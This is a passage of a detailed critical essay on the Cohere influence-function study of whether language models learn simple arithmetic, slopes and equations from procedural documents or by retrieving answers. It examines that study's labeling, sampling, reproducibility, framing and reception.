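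To describe the top documents more systematically, the researchers paired each mathematical query with each of its top 500 documents. They then asked Command R+ to label how the query and document were related, using a list of labels they had written. Each column covers 10,000 pairs, because there were 20 questions of each type, and a pair could receive several labels.

| Label | Arithmetic, 7B | Slopes, 7B | Slopes, 35B | Equations, 35B |
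|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar operations on similar numbers | 2,246 | 7,312 | 8,340 | 10,717 |
| Code that contains arithmetic | 4,038 | 5,035 | 4,617 | 1,417 |
| Similar formatting | 2,223 | 4,675 | 4,141 | 5,533 |
| Superficial similarities | 1,391 | 2,222 | 2,291 | 1,105 |

The first figure for equations exceeds 10,000 because the researchers merged two labels, one for similar numbers and one for other numbers. For arithmetic they kept the labels separate, and 4,691 pairs received the label for similar operations on much larger or smaller numbers, about twice as many as for similar numbers. If these counts are accurate, they are evidence against the narrow recall hypothesis, because a document about other numbers can't supply the stored sums.

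But the labels are not very reliable. The researchers discarded the label for explicit step-by-step reasoning because Command R+ attached it to almost every document. Command R+ probably applied the slope label too often as well. It labeled 2,490 of the 7B model's 10,000 pairs, or 25 percent, as containing mathematics that calculates the slope between two numbers. Yet the documents that the researchers identified by hand, in equations and code combined, fill only 2 percent of the places in the top 100. The researchers may have missed some documents or applied a stricter standard, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

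Ruis and colleagues also do not report which labels Command R+ gave to random documents, or to the top documents for control queries. Without that baseline, we can't say how much more often influential documents received a label such as "similar formatting" or "code that contains arithmetic" than other technical text would have.

The equation questions fit the procedural account least well. Their most common label, with 13,434 uses, was for mathematics that contains linear equations but does not solve them. Documents that solve a linear equation received 2,415 labels, and code that does so received 475. An unsolved equation may teach a model what equations look like, but it doesn't show how to find *x*. In one example in the blog post, Command R+ applied the unsolved-equation label twice to a document that contained only inequalities. The low counts for solved equations fit the researchers'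 view that superficial features mainly explain the correlations between these questions.

A document can also be influential for many questions because it resembles their common template. When Chang and colleagues studied facts, passages that largely copied the form of the prompt still ranked at the top for many queries, even after a correction for the curvature of the training loss. They reduced the problem by giving less weight to the gradient directions that the queries had in common. Ruis and colleagues did not make this correction, and their slope questions differ only in the numbers. Here the correction might also weaken evidence of a shared procedure, since the procedure might use the same directions as the template. But if documents that explain slopes still ranked high after the correction, while documents with a similar layout dropped, the case for procedures would be much stronger.

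### Code at both ends of the ranking

The last analysis asks where the influential documents came from. Ruis and colleagues counted how many of the top documents belonged to each source in the corpus and divided by the number they would expect in a random selection. If a source makes up 1 percent of the corpus, we would expect one of its documents in a random 100, so 20 of them would give a multiplier of 20. These are the highest multipliers for the top 50 documents:

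| Source | Facts, 7B | Facts, 35B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and trivia | 27 | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 6 | not among the highest | not among the highest |
| StackExchange | underrepresented | underrepresented | 50 | 62 |

A multiplier of 62 means that StackExchange makes up less than 2 percent of the corpus, because at 2 percent even a list made up entirely of its documents would have a multiplier of only 50. The math and trivia category is less informative because it combines two kinds of text that the study needs to keep apart, and it is prominent for both kinds of question.

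Among documents ranked between about 5,000 and 50,000, other code is about twice as common as expected for the mathematical questions and half as common for the factual ones. Ruis and colleagues also checked the content of documents, not just the names of their sources. For the 7B model, they classified 500 of the documents that appeared most often among the top 5,000 for the mathematical questions. The great majority involved code, compared with a small fraction of random documents.

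They then did the same for the documents at the bottom of the rankings, which are predicted to make the completion less likely. The great majority of these also involved code, and the multipliers are almost identical to those for the top. If the scores are right, some code helps the models write these solutions and some hinders them by a comparable amount. They describe code as important for mathematical reasoning, which is fair if "important" means influential in either direction. The result is not evidence that adding code to a corpus would improve a model's mathematics. Experiments that train models with and without code test this more directly.

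StackExchange and code are also overrepresented among the influential documents for the mathematical control queries, which require no calculation. This further weakens the link between these sources and reasoning. They may be prominent because much of their text consists of questions with answers, or of short structured lines, like the completions.

The exceptions are scientific papers from arXiv, which are prominent for the mathematical questions but much less so for their controls, and Wikipedia, which is prominent for the factual questions but much less so for questions about invented places. Ruis and colleagues suggest that these two sources may be the ones that matter for reasoning and recall. The Wikipedia result is easy to accept, since an encyclopedia can't contain facts about a planet invented for the study. The arXiv result is more tentative, because the controls' completions are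 also shorter and contain less of the notation common in scientific papers.

### Could the sample have missed the answers?

The most serious alternative explanation is that the models did recall their mathematical answers, but from documents too rare to appear in the sample. The top-ranked documents would then be only the most influential of a relatively uninfluential set. Ruis and colleagues raise this possibility and note that it would reverse their conclusion, since the models would be relying on a few infrequent documents. It would also explain the second finding, because influence on the mathematical answers would look low if the most influential documents were missing from the sample.

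The chance that the sample misses a text depends on the size of the corpus, which the paper does not give. If the corpus was one trillion tokens, the sample of 2.5 billion would contain one document in 400. A text that occurs *n* times in the corpus would then have a 1 - (1 - 1/400)^*n* chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

| Occurrences in the corpus | Chance of appearing in the sample |
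|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

With a corpus of three trillion tokens, the chance that the sample includes the source of a given answer drops to 8 percent if that source occurs 100 times in the corpus, and to 57 percent if it occurs 1,000 times.

The sample is much less likely to have missed the sources of all the answers. The 20 arithmetic questions have 40 steps between them. If each step appeared in 100 documents in a one-trillion-token corpus, the sample should contain about ten of these 4,000 documents, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10,000. If each step appeared in only 10 documents, the sample should contain about one, and the chance that it contains none is 37 percent. Missed documents can therefore explain the results across the whole set only if the relevant text is very rare.

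Ruis and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting it. They first point out that the influential documents they found are clearly relevant, and that the sample contained the answers to many steps but these weren't highly influential. Even if the documents they found are relevant, more influential ones could still exist outside the sample. The point about the answers is stronger, but only for arithmetic, since the search found so few steps for slopes and equations.

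Their second reason is that influence is highly correlated across questions of the same type. This does little to answer the objection, because the correlations come from the 5 million sampled documents. They would be much the same whether or not a few rare documents elsewhere in the corpus contained the answers.

The third reason is that the control queries do not show the same pattern. This difference has no bearing on which documents the sample left out.

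Ruis and colleagues' fourth argument is the most persuasive. They find it implausible that a model would learn to subtract and multiply small numbers by memorising rare documents when demonstrations of these operations are everywhere. A rough calculation from the slope questions supports this. For the 35B model, the slopes and equations involve about 100 steps, and the search found 7 documents that stated one. If the search had found all such documents in the sample, a trillion-token corpus, 400 times the size of the sample, would contain about 7/100 × 400 = 28 copies of each step. The real number is higher because the search was incomplete, but it could still be small.

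There are 101 × 101, or about 10,000, subtraction problems that use two whole numbers between 0 and 100. To solve most slope problems by recall, the model would have to memorise a large share of the answers, many of them from perhaps a few dozen copies each, along with a similar set of divisions. It could memorise some, particularly the smallest and most common, but it is hard to believe that it memorised nearly all of them and learned nothing from the patterns that connect them.

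This argument depends on how rare the sums are, not on influence scores. Cohere could test it by using an ordinary text search of the full corpus to count how often each subtraction from the slope questions appears, then checking whether the models make more mistakes on the rarest ones.

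## Checking the result without Cohere's data

Nobody outside Cohere can run that search, because the company has not released the corpus. Outsiders can still check parts of the study with the materials listed in the reproducibility statement at the end of the paper. Ruis and colleagues published a supplement containing all the queries, completions and search keywords, the correlation between every pair of queries, and a selection of pretraining documents. The paper gives the settings for each experiment and the prompts for Command R+. An online demo shows some documents from the top and bottom of the rankings, and anyone can download a later version of the 35B model.

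The demo is still online. The supplement is a separate file linked from the blog post. Anyone planning a check should first make sure the link works, because the paper shows the full set of correlations only as a coloured grid.

### Recalculating from the released files

The easiest check is to mark the models' answers. A reader with the completions could check in an afternoon whether the 7B model got only about 27 of its 40 mathematical questions right. Ruis and colleagues note that both models get the sign wrong in the blog post's example of a slope question. The count matters because a document that makes a wrong answer more likely may not teach the correct procedure.

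The released completions should also show which text the researchers scored. The paper prints two different 7B completions for the question about the tallest mountain. One places Everest in the Himalayas and gives its height in feet. The other places it between Nepal and Tibet and gives the height in metres and feet, as does the trivia list that ranks first for this question. If the researchers scored the second version, part of the list's influence could come from the matching format.

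A more important check uses the correlations. The published averages for each type of question leave out pairs whose correlation was not statistically significant. With 5 million documents, a correlation fails the usual 5 percent test only if it is within about 0.0009 of zero, so the omission hardly affects the averages for slope questions. It could affect those for factual questions. If 300 of the 780 factual pairs failed the test and the other 480 averaged 0.06, the average for all pairs would be about 0.04. The contrast with slope questions would then be slightly larger than reported.

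Sorting the slope pairs by layout would show how much of their correlation comes from sharing a layout. For the 35B model, control queries had an average correlation of 0.05 to 0.10 with other types of query, which Ruis and colleagues attribute to things like format or topic. If slope pairs with different layouts still correlate well above that level, layout does not fully explain the correlation. If their correlation drops to that level, there is little evidence left that a shared procedure contributes to it.

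Because the pairs overlap, an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. It would be better to shuffle the layout labels among the 20 questions several thousand times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

Readers can use the same file to test the claim that influence does not transfer between types of problem, such as equations and slopes. The test covers every pair of queries and all 5 million documents, so the authors' choice of examples can't affect the result. Even if the correlation is near zero, a few documents could still help with both types.

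The file does not contain the sizes of the scores. A reader can measure each completion's length, but also needs the total influence on each completion to check whether length explains why documents appear to influence mathematics less.

### Reading the released documents

The supplement includes documents in which the researchers found answers, and some of the 20 documents that demonstrate a slope calculation. It includes only one example document for each calculation step, so if 6 - 4 = 2 appeared in four documents, readers would see one of them. They therefore cannot recount the 43 documents with steps that the researchers found for the 7B model. They may be able to count how many of the 20 arithmetic questions had a step somewhere in the sample, which would be useful because the blog post gives this number as both 13 and 11.

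The demo contains about 80 documents for 200 queries. A visitor can select a query, sort the documents by influence and open the full 512 tokens of each.

Readers can check what the researchers accepted as an answer by reading the documents. For the question about the capital of Belgium, they accepted the French news article that calls Brussels the bilingual capital. They counted a forum post about a number puzzle as containing 5 + 4 = 9 because one line of its output includes 4+5=9. Both standards are generous, so these examples don't suggest that a stricter rule for sums produced the contrast between facts and mathematics.

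The printed keywords also show that the search of the lower ranks could have missed a document that gives a step in words. For one equation, they do not include "seventy divided by five".

The pretraining corpus may contain text in the same format as fine-tuning data, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. For example, the trivia list about Everest opens with the request "Write some general trivia questions and answers", followed by a reply, which looks like an exchange with an AI assistant. If such text is common, a similar question-and-answer layout could explain part of the influence even without any fine-tuning examples.

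Another document, from which the authors removed a username and a date, comes from RefinedWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. A reader could look for the full page there. Outsiders could also search RefinedWeb for sums such as 7 - 4 = 3, but they don't know how much of the collection Cohere used or what the company filtered out. A match would show that Cohere had access to a sum, but not how often it appeared in the models' training data.

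### Claims about missing answers

The authors selected most of the released documents because they contain an answer or a procedure. One such document is enough to show that a slope formula can rank near the top. To confirm that answers to the mathematical questions do not rank there, a reader would need all 500 top documents for each of the 40 mathematical queries, or 20,000 ranking positions per model.

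Even a random selection would be of little use. In the 7B model's top 500 lists for the 40 factual questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers 30 times, which is 0.15 percent of the 20,000 entries. A reader who drew 300 of these entries at random would find 0.45 answers on average. Almost two times in three, the reader would find none, and the factual lists would look as empty as the mathematical ones.

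Checking the claim that answers were in the sample but had little influence requires even more data, because a reader would have to find every document in the sample that states a relevant sum and look up its rank. The forum post with 4+5=9 ranks 2,140th for (5 + 4) * 2, so such documents can fall outside the top 500, but one example isn't enough to tell how often they do. A reader would need the corpus itself to rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample.

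### What the public weights can show

The public 35B model, c4ai-command-r-v01, differs from both the base model and the fine-tuned version that Ruis and colleagues used. According to the model card for a compressed copy, Cohere Labs' *c4ai command r v01 4bit*, the released model also went through preference training, which adjusts a model towards responses that people prefer. Users have to provide contact details and accept a non-commercial licence. *Command-R*, an entry in the OSAI Index's independent inventory of what AI developers release, lists no public checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

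The 7B model from the study was probably never released. Cohere Labs published Command R7B in December 2024, a month after the paper appeared. But Cohere gives that model a knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of its latest training text, of June 2024, three months after the company released the 35B model. Since the study's two models were trained on the same pretraining data, Command R7B is unlikely to be one of them, unless the later cutoff reflects only its fine-tuning. The reproducibility statement also mentions public weights only for the 35B. Without the 7B model, outsiders can't check the arithmetic results, because only that model was given arithmetic questions.

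With the 35B weights, an outsider could calculate how strongly the published documents influence the published completions, and compare their scores with those of other documents of similar length and type. If the published documents scored higher, the pattern would have persisted through the later training. That would not independently confirm the finding, because a method that responds mainly to layout could give the same result on both versions of the model.

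Lower scores wouldn't refute the study either, because the model has changed and an outsider without the corpus would have to estimate the curvature from other text. Scoring a few dozen documents also doesn't show how they rank among 5 million.

Outsiders could make better use of the weights by changing a document's text and recalculating its influence scores. For example, they could swap the numerator and denominator in the influential JavaScript function for slopes and leave everything else the same. If the function's score for the slope questions hardly changed, the score would depend more on topic and layout than on the correct procedure.

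The same approach works for completions. An outsider could write one slope solution as a numbered list, a paragraph and a few lines of code, then correlate the three versions' influence scores over a sample of public web pages. This would separate layout from procedure far better than the pairs in the paper, and it requires no documents from Cohere. But it needs a lot of hardware. At two bytes per number, the curvature description for the 35B model alone would fill about 640 gigabytes.

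### The private corpus, scores and code

Cohere has not released the corpus, its mixture of sources, the full rankings, the two scored versions of each model or the scoring code. The OSAI Index repeats Cohere's figure of 200 gigabytes for the corpus, or roughly 50 billion tokens at four bytes per token, but the study's sampling method suggests a much larger number. The study sampled six documents per batch, so its 5 million documents must have come from about 830,000 batches. If the corpus had 50 billion tokens, each batch would have only about 60,000 tokens. Models of this size usually train on millions of tokens per batch, and at 2 million per batch the corpus would have about 1.7 trillion tokens. The 200-gigabyte figure may describe an older dataset.

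The scores would be much easier to release than the text. One billion scores at four bytes each take up only 4 gigabytes. If Cohere published them with anonymous document numbers, the size of each document's gradient and a label for its source, outsiders could recalculate the totals per nat, the power laws and the overrepresentation of code. If Cohere also labelled the documents that contain answers, outsiders could check how those documents rank, although they would have to trust the labels.

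The researchers say they cannot publish their code because it is part of Cohere's internal infrastructure. They based it on kronfluence, a public program for EK-FAC influence functions, which they say cannot handle models above about 1 billion parameters. To test their version, they ran both programs on the fine-tuned GPT-2 model from their other checks. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.993. Across the 32 queries, an average of 46.7 of the top 50 documents were the same in both rankings, and the top three were almost always the same.

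This is strong evidence that the internal code calculates the basic formula correctly on a small model. It does not test the parts needed only at 7 and 35 billion parameters, including the compressed query gradients and the division of the curvature tables into blocks. The researchers checked those two shortcuts only against their own code, and the public program has no equivalent of the blocks.

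A serious programming error in the 7B run seems unlikely, because the top documents are so clearly relevant. An error seems slightly more likely in the 35B run, because the occasional document is irrelevant and the scores have near-zero correlation with the 7B scores. Cohere could reduce this doubt by repeating the comparison on a model close to 1 billion parameters, or by running its code on a public 7B model and releasing the scores.

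### Repeating the study on an open corpus

A repeat on an open model would fill most of the gaps. Olmo 3, whose training data Spiesberger and colleagues searched for reworded test questions, is a good candidate. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, the code and checkpoints from different stages. The repeat could keep the original design and correct its main weaknesses:

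1. Start with the released prompts and keep the types of question that the model can mostly solve. Count how often each step and each fact appears in the full corpus. Write every solution in several layouts, and make some factual answers as long as the worked solutions.
2. Draw 5 million documents at random from the whole training run, then add documents that are known to state the facts and steps. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for facts, so that a source could not be missing just because the sample left it out. The added documents have to stay out of the correlations and source counts, which depend on a random sample.
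3. Calculate all the gradients on the base model. Then repeat the calculation with query gradients from the fine-tuned model, as in the Cohere study, to see how much the mixture changes. Score the fine-tuning examples too, and use a few earlier checkpoints to see whether the important documents change during training.
4. Keep the original control queries, but match the lengths of their completions to those of the worked solutions. Add questions that look mathematical but require recall, such as the first ten decimal places of pi.
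5. Score the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, such as 21 and 22, as well as the whole completion.

The questions about pi would make a missing answer much more informative. If the method found documents containing the digits of pi but none containing 7 - 4 = 3, it would be harder to argue that the method can't find numerical answers.

The final step is to remove documents and train again. *Rewriting History* (2025) provides a method and public code for changing pretraining data and retraining a model, though it deals with factual knowledge. A test for slopes could remove documents that state the exact subtractions and divisions in the questions, documents that work out slopes with other numbers, or an equal number of random documents. If the model relies on recall, the first removal should reduce performance most, mainly on questions that use those calculations. If it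 learned the procedure from worked slopes, the second should reduce performance most and affect all the slope questions. Slopes suit this test better than subtraction because demonstrations of subtraction are too common to remove.

The scoring is affordable for a university group. Calculating gradients takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 10²⁰ operations for a 7B model and 2.5 billion tokens. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need 73 hours for that model and about 330 hours for the 32B model. Influence calculations are less efficient than ordinary training, so a cautious budget would allow ten times those hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the scoring would cost about $2,000 for the smaller model and $10,000 for the larger. Retraining costs more, because training a 7B model on 100 billion tokens would take about 2,900 hours, or $9,000, per run,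 and a convincing test needs several.

The tools have also improved since 2024. Sindlinger and colleagues scored their samples of 5 million sentences with the public Bergson library, though on much smaller models. Chang and colleagues scored an entire corpus 64 times the size of the Cohere sample.

Newer methods often store compressed document gradients, so researchers can add questions later instead of fitting them all into memory at the start. At 65,536 numbers per document and two bytes per number, 5 million documents would need about 655 gigabytes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more compact format to reduce both this storage and the memory required for the curvature correction. But compression can reduce accuracy, as TrackStar's lower correlation with retraining suggests, so a repeat of the study should also use EK-FAC on at least some of the documents.

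Repeating the study with open data would test whether the conclusion holds for another model. It couldn't verify Cohere's own numbers, and a different result might reflect a different corpus. The table lists what outsiders would need in order to check each part of the original study.

| Claim in the Cohere study | Material needed | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Influence correlates across questions of the same type | Correlations and completions | Both, in the supplement |
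| Documents influence mathematics less per nat | All scores and the probability of each completion | Plots and summary figures |
| Factual answers appear among the top documents | The documents with answers and their ranks | Many of the documents |
| Mathematical answers almost never do | All top 500 documents for each query | A selection |
| Steps are in the sample but mostly rank low | Every document with a step and its rank | One example per step |
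| Top documents demonstrate procedures | Those documents, and a count of similar ones in the sample | Some of the documents, no count |
| Code and StackExchange are overrepresented | Source labels, full rankings and the corpus mixture | Plots and summary figures |
| High-scoring documents shaped the models' answers | The corpus, training code and new training runs | Removal tests on fine-tuning data only |

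## How the authors framed the result and how researchers received it

Outsiders can check only part of the study, so most readers depend on how Ruis and colleagues describe their result. Some of their descriptions are much stronger than others.

| Place | Wording | What the wording implies |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning | A cause, in language models generally |
| Abstract | The approach is "unlike retrieval, and more like a generalisable strategy" | A comparison, for the models in the study |
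| End of the discussion | "in principle, it appears possible" for models to reason this way | It can happen |
| Conclusion of the blog post | The approximate retrieval hypothesis is "not always true" | There is at least one exception |

The evidence supports the last two much better than the first.

### The causal claim in the title

The word "drives" in the paper's title combines two causal claims: that documents score highly because they contain a procedure, not because of their notation, layout or subject, and that these documents gave the models their ability to solve the problems. The researchers tested neither claim directly. They never changed the procedure in a document while keeping its layout, and when they removed data and retrained a model, the data they removed were only fine-tuning examples.

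In both the paper and the blog post, the authors put "caused" in quotation marks when they say they are looking for the documents that caused a completion. The title doesn't qualify its claim in this way, and it doesn't mention that the study covered two models from one company and three kinds of school exercise. A title that matched the evidence would say that documents demonstrating a procedure are among those with the highest estimated influence on simple mathematical solutions.

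Some wording in the main text is also too strong. The authors write that they "falsify" the idea that superficial similarity between the questions causes the correlations, because the control queries mostly showed no correlation. But the controls mainly test the wording of the questions, not the layout of the working. The authors also attribute "most" of the correlation to the reasoning procedure and some to formatting, though no analysis in the study separates the two contributions. In the blog post, Ruis and colleagues more safely describe a combination of the two without saying which matters more.

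According to the abstract, the models' strategy "synthesises" procedural knowledge from documents. Influence functions score each document separately, so they can suggest that ten pages about slopes each made a completion more probable, but not that the model combined information from different pages. Ten pages that all taught the same formula would produce the same scores.

### What counts as procedural knowledge

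The abstract's statement that influential documents "often contain procedural knowledge" is true in the sense that documents with a procedure for finding a slope reached the top 100 for most of the slope questions. But they filled few of those places, so a typical influential document did not contain such a procedure.

Ruis and colleagues also define procedural knowledge broadly, to include both general descriptions of a procedure and applications of a similar one. A page of worked sums therefore counts even if it never explains subtraction. This makes it easier to justify the claim that influential documents "often" contain procedural knowledge, but it also makes the contrast with retrieval less clear.

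A worksheet line such as 7 - 4 = 3 gives part of the answer to (7 - 4) * 7, but for (12 - 5) * 2 it demonstrates subtraction with other numbers. Whether a text is an answer or a demonstration depends on the question, so a reader can't tell from the text which role it played in training.

### Learning within a type of problem

The authors say in the paper that their findings are limited to models learning from procedures within the same mathematical task. They are more explicit in the blog post, where they state twice that they found no evidence of transfer between types of problem.

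This test of transfer was limited because each model received only two types of mathematical question. The 7B model's two types do overlap, since the running arithmetic example starts with a subtraction and finding a slope takes two subtractions and a division. If the model had learned a general procedure for subtraction, we might expect documents that demonstrate it to influence both types. Yet the scores for questions of different types mostly had little or no correlation.

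The model may have learned separate routines for the two exercises. Alternatively, the scores may mainly reflect the layout and vocabulary of the solutions, which differ between the exercises. Or the model may have been so certain of the small subtractions that they hardly affected the scores. The first explanation fits the authors' account if "procedure" means something narrow, like a template for slope problems, but the other two would weaken it. Readers can't tell from the word "generalisable" in the abstract how narrow the procedures may be.

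### Advice on choosing pretraining data

The authors' advice to developers becomes firmer as the paper goes on. In the introduction, they write that pretraining data "may not need" to cover every possible case, and that a focus on high-quality demonstrations of procedures "could be more effective". In the discussion, they write "likely do not need", and the blog post's conclusion repeats this phrase. The results in between don't justify the change, because the study never compared models trained on different corpora or measured the quality of documents.

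Whether the advice is right depends on what counts as a case. If a case is a whole slope problem, the advice is almost certainly right, because more than 4 million pairs of points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100 have a whole-number slope, and no developer would try to include a solution for each. If a case is a single step, the advice is less certain. There are only about 10,000 subtractions with numbers in that range, so a large corpus could contain many of them, and the researchers did not establish which ones were missing.

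The 35B model had difficulty with equations whose unknown is not *x*. More examples with other letters might well have helped, which would be a reason to cover more variations within a task rather than fewer.

The authors also recommend covering diverse reasoning tasks, which makes sense if there is little transfer between them. A corpus would then need demonstrations of both slopes and equations, because examples of one would not help a model with the other. But developers would still have to cover every type of problem, even if they didn't have to cover every case, and the study doesn't show how finely they would have to divide the types.

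### The claim about retrieval

In the blog post's conclusion, Ruis and colleagues report "no evidence" that the models relied on answers to simple reasoning steps, and infer that the approximate retrieval hypothesis is "not always true". The inference works only if their search would probably have found such evidence had it existed. The search often failed to find facts that the models must have recalled. "No evidence" is also a little too strong, because for two of the 7B model's questions, the search found every step of the answer among the top documents. In one case, the steps were in the documents ranked 67th and 83rd. Ruis and colleagues had reasons to discount these matches, but a sceptic could count them as weak evidence of recall.

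The conclusion is modest, since one exception is enough to make a general hypothesis "not always true", and the 7B model's arithmetic is a reasonable candidate. But it would be an exception only to the narrow hypothesis in the blog post, and Kambhampati's broader account could still be true of the same completions.

In the introduction, Ruis and colleagues place retrieval and generalisable reasoning at opposite ends of a spectrum, and they "propose" that reasoning should draw a little from each of many documents. This is an assumption, and it does not fit well with the finding that influence on mathematical answers was, if anything, more concentrated in the top documents. On a spectrum, a model could also do some of both, such as recalling that 7 - 4 = 3 but having learned when to subtract.

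### What Ruis expected to find

The result surprised Ruis, who writes that she had expected the project to uncover contamination or some form of retrieval that was harder to interpret.

Ruis's account makes it less likely that the team missed answers because it hoped not to find them. But a flaw in the method could also produce an unexpected result. If the scores for documents that state sums are systematically too low, the result would have surprised her in the same way.

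### The authors' own caveats

Near the end of the paper, just after discussing whether their sample missed rare but important documents, Ruis and colleagues write that interpretability research like theirs can only provide "evidence, and not proof". They also ask for studies of other kinds of reasoning, such as inductive reasoning, which means inferring a general rule from examples.

They state that they do not claim contamination is harmless or that language models reason robustly. In the introduction, they cite work on both the strengths and the brittleness of model reasoning, and note a common finding that performance depends on how often similar problems occur in the training data. In the discussion, they say that a model can overfit to contaminated data that appears often enough.

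In her blog post, Ruis tries to reconcile these points by suggesting that a model may use a procedure for some kinds of reasoning and something closer to retrieval for others. She expects models to memorise answers that occur too often, and thinks contamination probably improves scores on the affected benchmarks while making reasoning less robust overall. She presents these ideas as her opinion, and the study did not test them.

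She also writes that language models without tools clearly do not reason formally, in the sense of applying programs to variables, and that their reasoning still depends on the statistics of the pretraining data. This limits what "procedure" means in the study. A short program for finding slopes works equally well for any two points that are not on a vertical line, whereas a model's learned procedure may work well for familiar numbers and layouts and fail for others.

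The abstract specifies two models and three simple tasks but omits all of these caveats. People who read only the title and abstract will therefore come away with a stronger claim than those who finish the paper.

### Peer review

The paper passed peer review without a change of title. Ruis and colleagues presented it at ICLR on 25 April 2025 as a poster, the standard format for accepted papers there. The abstract on the conference site still ends by contrasting retrieval with a generalisable strategy. The November 2024 preprint already included the remark that reasoning depends on the frequency of similar problems, so the authors did not add it in response to reviewers.

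ICLR publishes reviews and author replies on the website OpenReview, where readers can see which objections came up. Acceptance does not mean that anyone repeated the analysis. The reviewers, like other outsiders, could not have recalculated the rankings without the corpus.

### Enthusiastic retellings

Within two weeks of the paper's release, Tim Kellogg, who writes about AI on his personal website, recommended it in a thread on 2 December 2024 (Kellogg, 2024, *🚨 Alert*). He praised it for being easy to follow and for answering each of his doubts in the next paragraph. He thought it showed "conclusively" that a model learns the mathematical process and that its approach allowed the authors to prove this "irrefutably", though the authors themselves claim only to have evidence for it.

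Kellogg also wrote that the answers to the reasoning problems were in the training data, but that the model "chose not to use" them and relied on similar problems that showed the process. This goes beyond the paper, because the researchers found few complete answers anywhere in their sample and hardly any steps for the slope and equation questions.

The model also made no choice about its training documents, because it doesn't have access to them when it answers a question. They affected the model earlier, during training. The authors repeatedly write that models "rely on" documents, which a reader could take to mean that the model looks something up.

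A model might get better at predicting the next token by storing text, learning a procedure, or both. In the thread, Kellogg also mistakenly takes the description of language models as "just doing next token prediction" to mean that they only retrieve, and he treats the study as a refutation. Ruis ends her blog post by saying that the findings show the surprising capabilities that can emerge from scaling up next-token prediction.

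A July 2025 review in the newsletter Mike's Daily Paper follows the paper more closely. It repeats the qualification that models can "in principle" reason in this way, and it mentions that the authors did not analyse the whole corpus or the fine-tuning stage. It presents the result as a challenge to the "stochastic parrot" view that language models merely recombine patterns from their training text. It also describes the models as applying abstract procedures to novel problems, but nobody established that the problems were novel, which would have required searching the whole corpus.

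The same review calls code an unsung hero and suggests that adding more of it to pretraining data could be a very effective way to improve reasoning. It leaves out that code was about as overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions less likely as among those that made them more likely. The study's authors leave open which kinds of code help and which hinder.

Other brief descriptions also make stronger claims than the paper. A page from the UMBC KAI2 Lab, a university research group, cites the study when discussing how to teach models to reason. It uses the word "demonstrates" and refers to where reasoning performance "primarily arises". To support "primarily", the researchers would have had to compare how much different sources contribute, including fine-tuning, which they left out.

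The interview series Machine Learning Street Talk brought the work to a wider audience with *How Do AI Models Actually Think?* (2025), a 78-minute conversation with Ruis. In the episode description, the series calls her research "groundbreaking" and asks whether models primarily rely on retrieval or develop procedural knowledge. The paper places the two on a spectrum, and this question makes them sound more like alternatives. According to the chapter list on VoiceRank, the sections on procedural knowledge, influence functions and code take up about 16 minutes. Most of the rest covers broader subjects such as creativity, agency and AI safety.

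### Use and criticism by other researchers

Data attribution researchers have modeled their own experiments on the study. Sindlinger and colleagues credit it for their sampling approach, and they too score 5 million pieces of text instead of a whole corpus.

The same paper criticizes the evidence. Its abstract says that earlier evaluations of influence functions on pretraining data "only assumed that they work as intended". This is somewhat unfair to Ruis and colleagues, who ran removal tests, although only on fine-tuning data. The more specific objection, that they did not isolate the property they were interested in, is correct. They had no version of the corpus without slope procedures, and no model trained on one.

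This objection would not be easy to meet for arithmetic. The test by Sindlinger and colleagues requires a property that specific training examples carry. They acknowledge that a model may instead acquire a property by combining what it learned from many examples, in which case removing the examples that contain the property doesn't fully isolate it. Models probably learn subtraction this way.

The two groups also interpret the same numbers differently. Ruis and colleagues say that the answers to factual questions "often" appear among the top documents. Sindlinger and colleagues write that supporting documents reach the top 500 in "only" 30 to 55 percent of cases. The figures are high compared with those for the mathematical questions, but low if the method is expected to find the source of a recalled fact.

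Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kowal and colleagues. The standard definition of influence measures a document's effect on the loss for the whole test text. Kowal and colleagues found that this tends to bring up examples related to generic concepts in the text, and that targeting a specific concept finds the relevant examples more directly. The Cohere study scored whole completions, so its rankings could reflect mathematical writing in general as well as the method for finding a slope.

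These responses hardly mention the private corpus. Kellogg does not bring it up, and Mike's Daily Paper does not list it among the limitations. The objection about verification would apply just as much to a study of public data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge the issue most plainly, opening their reproducibility statement by saying that the models and pretraining data are proprietary. Yet Kellogg and the newsletter both repeat the claim that answers were in the data but had little influence, which nobody outside Cohere can check without the documents and their ranks.

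## Testing the claim with other models and new training runs

Much of the evidence for the Cohere result consists of rankings that only Cohere can inspect. But if language models generally learn simple mathematics from demonstrations of a method, models whose training data is public should learn it that way too, and removing such demonstrations from the training data should make a model worse at such mathematics.

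### Models with public training data

Searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no repeat of the Cohere study on an open corpus. The nearest equivalent, *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024), came out four months before the Cohere study. It examined the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and two smaller OLMo models. Both families were trained on corpora that anyone can search.

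They took pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often both appeared in the same document. Then they checked whether a model gave higher probability to the answer phrases that the corpus most often paired with the question. For trivia questions, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35. For GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they found no significant correlation in either model family.

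This matches the contrast between facts and mathematics in the Cohere study, but the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model solved about 3 percent. The Cohere researchers deliberately chose exercises that their models could mostly solve. When a model fails at nearly every problem, the relation between its probabilities and its corpus is weak evidence of how it works when it succeeds.

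Wang and colleagues also estimated the influence of pretraining documents by multiplying gradients at several points in training. Documents had the most influence on the trivia answers, but the researchers left GSM8K out of this analysis, so it doesn't compare trivia with calculation.

### Removing worked examples from pretraining

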